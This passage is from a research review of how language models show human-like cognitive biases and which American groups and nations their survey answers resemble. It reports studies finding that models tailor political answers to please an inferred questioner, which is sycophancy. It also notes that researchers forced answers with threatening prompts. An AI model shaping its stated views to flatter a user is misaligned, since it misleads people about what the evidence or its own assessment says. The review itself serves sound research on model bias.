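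Comparisons between related open models, whose trained parameters are public, gave some indication of where the two groups come from. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, and a variant of it trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. Ge and colleagues saw the same split between the ordinary and "thinking" versions of Qwen3-30B and of Olmo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. They conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the main difference. This is plausible, but "thinking" versions differ from ordinary ones in more than their mathematical training. Ge and colleagues also tested copies of the open models saved at successive stages of post-training and found no systematic effect of the later stages. They suggest that the split may arise earlier, when the models first learn from example answers.

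The form of the question also affected choices. When a list of past results replaced the stated odds, every advanced model moved closer to the human choices and further from the payoff maximiser. The shift was large for conversational models and mostly moderate for reasoning models. People, however, moved towards the maximiser. Asking for a one-sentence explanation made most models choose more like the maximiser, but asking for a mathematical explanation often reversed part of that change.

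### The 600-lives problem with more to read

Chandramouli and Gernand stayed closer to the original framing experiment. They used four scenarios (a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire) that each put 600 units at risk. The safe option kept a third of them, and the risky option kept all or none. The researchers gave six models each scenario in both gain and loss wording. All six answered without a reasoning stage.

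Before choosing, a model could open a limited number of the seven information cards, which covered topics like cost, timing and reliability. The table shows the wording gap in percentage points, which is the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
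| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models showed the human pattern. In four of them, the gap between the two wordings was larger than the 50 points Tversky and Kahneman found among their students. The models differed mostly in their responses to the loss wording, under which Llama 4 Maverick took the safe option 5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 70%.

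Every gap was smaller with two cards than with none, but this doesn't show that information made the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble. The models chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time under gain wording, so pushing them towards safety would mainly change their answers under loss wording and narrow the gap, even if the wording still mattered as much. The prompt format also differed between the no-card and two-card conditions. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap grew from 36 to 66 points as the limit rose from two cards to four.

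The researchers also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students at Penn State University. When students opened at most one card before deciding, they chose the safe option 19 points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. When they opened more cards, there was no clear difference. Every model had a gap larger than 19 points when it saw no cards. But the students' gap also reflects topic and order, because they always saw the outbreak and the fund as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire as losses.

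### Management decisions, and more time to think

Kraishan tested whether thinking for longer reduces bias in language models, as many psychologists believe it does in people. The test used 30 items from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. The six were anchoring, framing, loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains), escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing project because of what has already gone into it), availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes).

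Kraishan tested seven models from four families, comparing answers with and without reasoning within each family. Kraishan requested different limits on the length of the reasoning and recorded how much the models produced. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens (pieces of words) whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 1,600 and often exceeded the smallest limit.

Reasoning didn't reduce bias. When Kraishan measured the size of the bias regardless of its direction, the reasoning version was slightly more biased than its comparator in all four families, by 0.031 on average, a difference small enough to be chance. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer. But some models, including GPT-5.1, were tested over only a narrow range of reasoning lengths, so the GPT-5.1 result is weak evidence about the effect of much longer reasoning.

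Only anchoring affected the models in the same direction as it affects people. Availability had no effect, and the other four biases went in the opposite direction in all seven models. With five items per bias, this reversal was statistically reliable only for framing. Overcorrection may explain some of the reversal, since training data contains many warnings against the sunk-cost fallacy, but the experiment did not test this. Kraishan also tried instructing the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered the anchoring score on all five items, but with so few items the reduction fell just short of statistical significance.

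Other studies also found anchoring in the human direction, though its size varied a lot. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) adapted an experiment in which experienced legal professionals rolled two dice before deciding on a criminal sentence. Those who rolled a 3 gave 5.28 months on average, and those who rolled a 9 gave 7.81. The researchers told Jev, a commercial model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text, the sum of two dice and asked it to sentence a shoplifter. Its average sentence rose from 6.25 months with a 3 to 6.55 with a 9, about an eighth of the human effect. The difference was still statistically clear because the researchers collected 500 answers for each sum.

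Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of models haggle over second-hand goods. In one condition, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. They scored the seller on a scale where 0 is the lowest price it could accept and 1 is its target price. The seller's average score rose from 0.61 to 0.98 with GPT-4o on both sides, and from 0.15 to 0.78 with Llama 3. Telling the buyer about the tactic only partly reduced its effect. The reasoning models o1 and QwQ were less susceptible as buyers, contrary to what Kraishan found on the management items. But an opening price is a clue to what the seller will accept, so a buyer that raises its offer may be drawing a sensible inference. Some of the difference between reasoning models and others may also come from bargaining skill.

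### Why the studies disagree

Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models were nearly immune to framing, while Kraishan found that reasoning made no difference. The choice of models can't explain much of this, since both studies tested GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The difference in tasks is a better explanation. Ge and colleagues used choices between gambles, which can mostly be settled by arithmetic such as multiplying 0.7 by 100, and reasoning models have had a lot of training in such arithmetic. Kraishan asked how far a manager should revise a plan, which no calculation can settle, so there may be nothing for the additional reasoning to correct.

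The studies also score models differently. On Kraishan's scale, a reasoning model that moves from −0.25 to −0.30 becomes more biased by the unsigned measure and less human by the signed one. Ge and colleagues mainly measured how close models came to a payoff maximiser and to people. Kraishan also cites Knipper and colleagues' study of eight biases, in which the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better but did not improve as much on other biases.

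The disagreement about the direction of the framing effect is harder to resolve. All six models in the card experiment shifted as people do, while all seven in Kraishan's study shifted the other way. The two studies used different question formats and mostly different models. Chandramouli and Gernand offered a choice between a sure thing and a gamble, while Kraishan asked for a position on a 7-point or 11-point scale.

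Giving advice is another task without a calculable answer. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, finance, careers and consumer rights, in which someone considers a consequential step such as a treatment or an investment. One version gave the chance of a good outcome, for example 60%, and another gave the chance of not getting it, in this case 40%. The model could recommend the step, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

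Across seven models, the recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases. It flipped between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases, and nearly all the other changes were to or from "uncertain". Loss wording generally made the advice more cautious. In 1,301 of the 2,153 changes, "uncertain" became "no", and in another 681, "yes" became "uncertain". Random variation can't account for the effect, because when three of the models were retested with the same wording, their answers varied much less.

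GPT-4o-mini was the most sensitive, changing 63% of its recommendations, compared with about a third for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ge and colleagues had placed Gemini 2.5 Pro among the reasoning models that framing hardly affected, so its resistance seems to depend on the kind of problem. In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7% by converting the probability into a standard form.

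Psychologists distinguish between framing the outcomes of a choice and framing a quality of a single option. The 600-lives problem frames outcomes, and people gamble more when they read about deaths. When a single option is framed, people tend to rate the same operation more favourably if they read its survival rate than if they read its death rate. The models' caution under loss wording fits this second pattern, so it need not contradict the 600-lives result. Zhang and colleagues did not collect people's own decisions on these scenarios, so only the direction of the effect can be compared with people.

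### A famous problem and an edited copy

To check for memorised answers, Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev the original 600-lives problem and an edited version with the same structure, 500 times in each wording.

Jev almost always chose the certain option. In the famous original version, it did so in 100% of the gain-worded trials and 97% of the loss-worded ones, a much smaller drop than the 50 points among people. But the probabilities behind its choices moved a lot. Loss wording made the gamble more likely in the original, as it does in people, raising its probability by 34 points, but lowered that probability by 11 points in the edited version.

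Familiarity also mattered in a test of the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together more likely than one of them alone. For example, people rate someone as more likely to be both a member of some profession and an activist than to be a member of that profession. Jev answered the original problem correctly in all 500 trials and an edited version wrongly in all 500, with an average stated confidence of about 95% in the wrong answers. In a follow-up with 30 conjunction problems, it got 54% of the answers wrong, and its accuracy varied greatly with the wording and the order of the options.

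Memorisation would explain these results, because books and articles that quote the original conjunction problem usually also explain the answer. But the evidence is suggestive at best, because the framing test has only one edited version, any edit also changes details that might matter, and the evidence comes from a single model built for quick decisions.

The card experiment may have a related problem, because the models may have recognised the template of the original problem. A fund and a wildfire are new topics, but every scenario kept the famous 600 units and the option of saving exactly a third. Of the framing studies, the one closest to the original problem found the most human-like shifts, as we would expect if familiarity were part of the cause.

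### Doing nothing and saying no

Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal harm caused by action. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared this bias in models and people. In their first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to the same 22 dilemmas. Thirteen of the dilemmas set a moral rule against a greater good, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group.

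Models endorsed inaction more often than people did in the moral dilemmas, and they showed the same preference in the dilemmas about self-interest. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. Models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. For example, they would nearly always advise someone who hates their job to stay in it if the job helps many people.

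The second study, with 474 people, found that most models leaned towards answering "no", a bias that people hardly share. The models' advice could therefore flip when a question asked about not doing something instead of doing it. A third study repeated both findings with everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". The difference between the two phrasings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier preprint of this work, GPT-4o was an exception to the "no" bias.

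Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find where these biases come from. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the chatbot version had strong omission and yes-no biases, while the base model and Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments, did not. The researchers conclude that chatbot training probably caused both biases. Itzhak and colleagues had already found that instruction tuning can add biases that a base model lacks. The Llama comparison was small and covered only one model family, and base models tend to answer questions erratically, which could hide a bias.

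Chatbots therefore show omission bias in the same direction as people, but the bias may not come from the human text they were pretrained on. Raters who reward cautious replies could produce the same pattern even if the model had learned nothing about how people reason about harm.

People who answer surveys often agree with whatever a question proposes, a tendency called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models it tested tended to answer "no" instead, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, turning a neutral choice between A and B into a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%.

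Newer models vary more. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) asked ten recent models about twenty moral dilemmas, 1.35 million times in total, to separate the possible causes of yes-no bias. A model might favor an answer because of the word itself, its position or the verdict it gives on the proposal. Huang varied the order of the options, asked whether the model approved or opposed, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Huang scored each factor between −1 and 1.

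With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest apparent bias, −0.91. Of this, −0.70 was a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 was a bias towards whichever option came last. The model had almost no preference about the verdict itself. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, seemed nearly unbiased on the usual test (−0.08), but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, which is closer to human acquiescence than to the earlier "no" bias. Reasoning changed the mix of biases without removing them, though Claude Opus 5 had only small ones at its highest reasoning setting.

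The same models gave much more stable answers when Huang asked them to rate each option on a scale or state a decision in their own words. So much of what looks like a shifting moral opinion is sensitivity to the answer format. Oh and Demberg (2025) had already found, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral choices.

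Format is also a problem for the main follow-up on omission bias. To run a larger test than the PNAS study, which used 13 moral dilemmas, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built 218 scenarios for *OMIT the Action*, each in two versions. One scenario involves a badly injured deer. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if asked to, and the question is whether to ask. In the second, the friend will do it unless stopped, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times has chosen inaction twice, although the deer survives in the first version and dies in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias.

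The share of scenarios with this pattern ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models of the same family did better.

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B and 27B) | 55.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 49.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B and 27B) | 27.4% | 16.5% |

In the deer example, and in Lee and colleagues' definition of the bias, inaction always corresponds to "no". A model that simply tends to answer "no" would get a high omission score even if it didn't favor inaction. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the lowest omission score, answered "yes" to both versions in 23% of scenarios, so its low score may only reflect a tendency to answer "yes".

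The percentages also depend on how the researchers picked the scenarios. They kept only those on which a language model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. This raised the average rate to about 30%, compared with about 17% on a random sample of all the valid scenarios. Lee and colleagues didn't test people on the scenarios, so it's unknown whether the smaller models still show more omission bias than people do.

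### How often the bias is human

Models shifted in the same direction as people on anchoring in each of the studies above that tested it, and on omission in the moral dilemmas that Cheung and colleagues used. Framing results depended on the format. Conversational models followed people closely on problems resembling the original one, but shifted in the opposite direction on management decisions. The biases in Kraishan's remaining items were absent or seemed to be reversed. According to Kraishan's summary, Knipper and colleagues tested eight biases across a wider set of models and found behaviour consistent with the bias in 18% to 57% of instances.

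Models' biases less often match people's in size. Only a few of these studies collected human answers to the same questions, and in those the models' biases were usually larger. Conversational models had larger framing gaps than the Penn State students, and the models in the PNAS study had larger omission and yes-no biases than the American participants. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) similarly reports that many of the models' biases in clinical recommendations were larger than those of practising doctors. But Jev's anchoring effect was far smaller than that of the legal professionals, and reasoning models barely responded to framing when they could calculate the best gamble.

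## Opinion polls: which Americans the models answer like

Many poll questions have no right answer, but researchers can still compare a model's answers with those of different groups of people. The United States is a convenient place to start because the Pew Research Center regularly surveys thousands of Americans on their opinions and records their age, income, religion and politics.

### From a poll question to a score

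Most later work builds on the method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers show a model a multiple-choice question from a Pew poll, with lettered options, and record the probability the model gives to each letter as the next piece of text. Suppose the options run from A ("a great deal") to D ("not at all"), and a model gives the four letters 6%, 12%, 18% and 24%. The researchers ignore the remaining 40%, which goes to other text, and rescale the four figures to add up to 100%, which gives 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. They treat this as the model's spread of opinion and compare it with the shares of people who chose each option. If a question lets people decline to answer, the researchers compare refusals separately.

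The opinion alignment score measures how close the two spreads are:

opinion alignment = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)].

N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of answers needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all the answers by one option counts as 1. The score takes the order of the options into account, so if everyone polled answered "a great deal", a model that answered "a fair amount" would score higher than one that answered "not at all".

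Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people chose A, B, C and D, and the model chose them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. To match the human distribution, we move 30% of the model's answers three steps from D to A and 10% one step from C to B. The distance is 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1, and the score is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. The table compares this model with two others on the same question.

| Model's answers | A | B | C | D | Score |
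|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse of the human answers | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Always the most common human answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |

The model that answers at random gets the highest score, although it has no information about what people think. A model that always gives the most popular answer scores no better than one that gets public opinion backwards. So a score of 0.8 sounds high but may mean very little.

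Researchers can also get a spread of answers from a model by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or by asking the model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto compared these methods and found that the estimated percentages came closest to the human answers. Models that could describe a group's opinions accurately often failed to reproduce them when answering question by question. The choice of method can therefore change how representative a model looks.

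### Nine models and sixty groups

Santurkar and colleagues used 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls, on topics from science and guns to personal relationships, to compare nine models' answers with those of the American public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. The models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and ranged from 350 million to 178 billion parameters. Four were base models and five had post-training, though this division may not be exact because the companies published little about the training.

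None of the models matched the public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

The researchers also asked which groups each model was closest to. The base models were closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to liberal, wealthy, well-educated and less religious people, while AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models. The table gives some scores for four OpenAI models.

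| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 (post-trained) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
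| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

The differences between groups are small, especially for the base models. For davinci, conservatives and liberals are nearly tied. Compared with davinci, text-davinci-003 matches every group less closely, with scores lower by 0.053 for liberals and 0.111 for the very conservative. Liberals became the closest group because their score fell less.

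This fall is partly because text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, while real Democrats were more divided. It matched liberals and moderates much better when Santurkar and colleagues compared it with each political group's most common answers instead of the full distribution of answers. They describe the result as close to a caricature of those groups.

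All nine models matched some groups poorly, including people aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that post-training data might be one reason. The workers who rated answers for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. But the companies did not publish who rated answers for the models in the study. Raters also can't explain why the base models matched older people poorly, since those models had no raters.

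The group a model answered most like also changed with the topic. Depending on the model, the closest group on a topic matched the closest group overall for 39% to 62% of topics, averaged over attributes such as religion and income. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which leaned liberal overall, were closer to conservatives on the topic of religion.

Finally, they tried steering the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They described each group in three ways: as an answer to an earlier survey question, as a short written self-description, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question, they kept whichever method worked best, which makes steering look somewhat better than it would be in practice. Every model except ada generally moved closer to the group it was imitating, but only modestly. Scores tended to rise by a similar amount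 for all groups, so a model that fitted some groups worse than others by default still did after steering.

### When closeness only measures how divided a group is

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, raised a serious objection to this kind of comparison. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey, which covers topics such as sex, health insurance and income. The models had between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, and the human data came from about 3.2 million people.

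Census answers are spread much more evenly on some questions than on others. People split almost equally between male and female, but most say no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The researchers measured this spread with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when every option is equally common. The entropy of a given model's answers varied little from question to question. It differed more between models and tended to rise with their size.

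Much of this came from a preference for the letter A. The researchers measured the preference by shuffling which answer went with which letter and calculating

A-bias = share of choices going to A − 1 / number of options.

On a question with two options, a model that always picks A would have an A-bias of 0.5. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to pick the same letter every time. Reversing the options in the question about sex could make GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, appear to represent a mostly female population.

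The order of options also influences people, who tend to favour those near the top of a list, whereas the models favoured the letter A even when it was not at the top. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested models on reworded survey questions, including some with the scale reversed, so that "nothing at all" came before "a lot". According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, it also found that the models' response biases were generally unlike people's.

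The researchers averaged each model's answers over many different orders to remove the effect of answer letters and order. The base models' answers were then spread almost perfectly evenly on every question, whatever the model's size. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

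A model that spreads its answers almost evenly across the options will look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. For example, a model that answers at random, and so has no opinions, scores 0.93 against a group that splits 30/30/20/20 over four options, but only 0.63 against one that splits 70/20/10/0.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew polls too. People with low incomes gave the most even answers of any income group, as did moderates among political groups and Protestants and Catholics among religious groups. Santurkar and colleagues had found these groups closest to the base models. People over 65 and widowed people, two of the groups that no model matched well, gave the least even answers in their categories.

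This is a good explanation of the base-model results, where groups differed by only a few hundredths. It explains the liberal shift after post-training less well, because a model that puts 99% of its probability on one option isn't answering evenly, at least for any one order of options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift could still be an artefact of the order and labels of the options. But Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in different orders and reported that their findings held. And in the original order, three large post-trained models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, did not follow the evenness pattern.

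The census questions are also an odd test for a model, which has no sex, income or health insurance, so it may be reasonable for its answers to be spread evenly across the options. The comparison with Pew's opinion questions is the more damaging part of the critique, because evenly spread answers about abortion or gun laws would suggest that the content of the questions is not affecting the model's answers.

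### Forced choices and free answers

Shuffling the options controls for the effects of their order and labels, but the multiple-choice format itself can also change a model's answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined this with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, but can't be neutral. The test then places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice.

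Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the statements and options without requiring them to choose. Four of the models, including both versions of GPT-4, never chose an option, and even the most compliant model failed to choose on about a quarter of the statements. Of 100 sampled replies without a choice, 95 included a disclaimer that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only 6 were outright refusals.

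They then tried increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't pick an option. GPT-3.5 usually complied, GPT-4 rarely did, and the Llama 2 models stopped answering when the threats appeared. A study that forces answers therefore measures answers the model would not normally give, and which models it can measure depends on the instructions it uses.

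The models' answers also depended on the exact wording of the prompt. The researchers wrote ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your view on" and "What is your opinion on". GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, stayed on the libertarian left throughout. But rewording the question could move each model's position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". It switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14.

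In the last experiment, the models had to take a clear position in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral switched on 23. Neither switched in the other direction on any statement. About two thirds of the changes on the economic scale were to the right, and most on the social scale were towards the libertarian end.

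The libertarian shift may come partly from the test itself. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) later found, in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, that 25 of the test's social statements lean right and only 10 lean left, so a model that disagrees more often, regardless of content, will look more libertarian. The economic statements are nearly balanced, so more frequent disagreement can't explain the shift to the right.

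Röttger and colleagues conclude that researchers should test models in the situations where people use them, check how much the results depend on wording, and make claims only about the setting they tested. Both models stayed in the same quarter of the test under every wording, so the results don't rule out a political lean, but they show that its size can't be measured with a single prompt.

### The lean in newer models

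Models released in 2025 still leaned left by default, though how far depended on the questions and on who seemed to be asking. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel gave 1,540 Pew questions to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the same distance measure as Santurkar and colleagues and counted how often each model's answer was closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'.

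All six models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57% to 63% of the questions. The two parties answer many of these questions similarly, and on those it means little which party a model is closer to. On the 293 questions where the parties differed most, the share rose to between 75% and 82%. All six models also scored left of centre on the Political Compass Test and on a political quiz from Pew.

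The researchers then repeated the 500 most partisan Pew questions with a sentence added before each. The table shows how often the answers were closer to Democrats'.

| Sentence before the question | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| The user is a progressive Democrat and wants the model's view | 85–93% |
| The user is a conservative Republican and wants the model's view | 14–43% |

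When the sentence instead introduced the user as a university researcher, the results stayed within five points of those with no sentence. The conservative sentence moved answers about eight times as far as the progressive one, measured by distance from the two parties' answers. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, changed the most, so reasoning did not make their political answers more stable.

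This experiment also helps answer the objection from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. The questions and the order of the options were the same in all conditions, so a preference for the letter A can't explain the changes in the models' answers. The answers depend on what the options mean, even if order still has some effect.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models lean left by default partly to please a questioner they presume is left-leaning. In a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. With no information about the user, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time, close to the 87% for a progressive user. When asked who was likely to be asking, the models usually named a researcher, pollster or academic.

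The answers to this follow-up are hard to interpret, because a model with a left-leaning default might give its own answer as the one the user wants. The conservative sentence could also work as an instruction to play a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right, which they think a fixed ideology would not produce. But if the sentence makes every model imitate a conservative, the models that start further left would also move more. The pattern across only six models can't distinguish these explanations. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean is real under the prompts that earlier studies used, and that it might remain under a truly neutral prompt, if one exists.

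The lean also appears outside questionnaires. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had eight models role-play 20 political scenarios and scored them from −100, most conservative, to +100, most liberal. Seven models averaged between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged about −8, but its answers varied too much for this to be a statistically reliable lean in either direction.

Models' apparent politics can change when the questions are more concrete. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared models' answers to Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, with their votes on Swiss referendum proposals. On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with parties on the left, as in earlier work. On the referendums, they were closest to two parties of the centre and centre-right. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar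 rates for progressive and conservative ones. Like the "no" bias in moral dilemmas, this general tendency to reject proposals can look like a political position. No one seems to have run the same comparison on American ballot measures, so it isn't clear whether the difference would appear there too.

*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found that most post-trained models scored differently on two surveys. It reports that changing the text before the question could not move these models to the right of centre. But the newer models Törnberg and Schimmel tested all crossed the middle on the Pew questions, possibly because they adapt more readily to the user, or because naming the user's politics is a stronger prompt.

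### Are base models really moderate?

Both the 2025 study of the two surveys and *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found base models near the political centre and post-trained models further left. The second paper compared base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 on 2022 and 2024 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. The base models scored close to people who lean towards neither party, except Llama's, which scored as a Democrat on the 2022 questions. The post-trained versions gave more consistently partisan answers, much like strongly partisan voters.

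This agrees with the shift that Santurkar and colleagues found, but a score in the centre can come from moderate opinions or no opinions. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, as a model answering at random would be. The estimates for base models in *Only a Little to the Left* were also very uncertain, because the models often answered badly.

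*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that the open model OLMo 3 leaned in the same direction at every stage of its training, in favour of policies such as more welfare spending and environmental protection. The base version, which had not yet been post-trained, leaned less strongly and showed no clear position on two of eight policy issues. So post-training may strengthen an existing lean as well as create one, and comparing finished models can't show how much it does of each.

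### Changes between releases

A model's political behaviour can also change between versions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared how Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July responded in the same conversations about abortion. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its replies to the first question and to the first attempt to pressure it. Grok 4.3 adapted its answers to conservative users but no longer to liberal ones. Grok 3 was no longer available by the time of the comparison, so it cannot be tested further.

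*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured even-handedness in many model releases by checking whether they respond with similar warmth and similar helpfulness to matched requests from opposite political sides. The average of the two scores, out of 100%, rose from 40% for GPT-4o to 65% for GPT-5, fell to 43% for GPT-5.2 and rose to 57% for GPT-5.5. Claude's average rose from 37% for Claude 3 Opus to 52% for Claude Opus 4.7. These scores don't show which side a model favours or which Americans it resembles, but they suggest that a result for one version may not hold for the next.

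The newer studies compare models with political parties or place them on a political scale, but do not break the results down by education or income. The finding that post-trained models answer like wealthier and better-educated Americans therefore still depends mainly on OpenAI's models from 2022 and earlier, and the differences between income groups were small even for those models. Törnberg and Schimmel's party comparison also relies on older human answers, from polls held between 2017 and 2021. If Democrats or Republicans have changed their minds on an issue since then, a model trained on more recent text could look further from a party than it is.

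## International surveys and psychological tests: which countries the models answer like

Comparing a model with groups of Americans in the Pew polls doesn't show whether its answers are especially American, so researchers use surveys that ask the same questions in many countries. The largest academic one, the World Values Survey, has run seven rounds since 1981. It asks representative samples of adults about religion, family, politics and trust, mostly in face-to-face interviews.

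### One model among 65 nations

Atari and colleagues compared a GPT model from OpenAI with 94,278 people in 65 nations who had answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They asked the model each question 1,000 times, to get a sample about as large as a country's. They grouped the nations and the model by how similar their answers were on 262 variables. The model was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and then to a cluster that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. It was furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

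In their main analysis, they correlated each nation's average human answers with the model's answers across all the variables, which gave one similarity figure per nation. They then compared these figures with a published scale of cultural distance from the United States, which covered 49 of the nations. The correlation was −0.70, so the model tended to answer less like people from nations that are culturally further from the United States. Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in the similarity figures (r² = 0.49).

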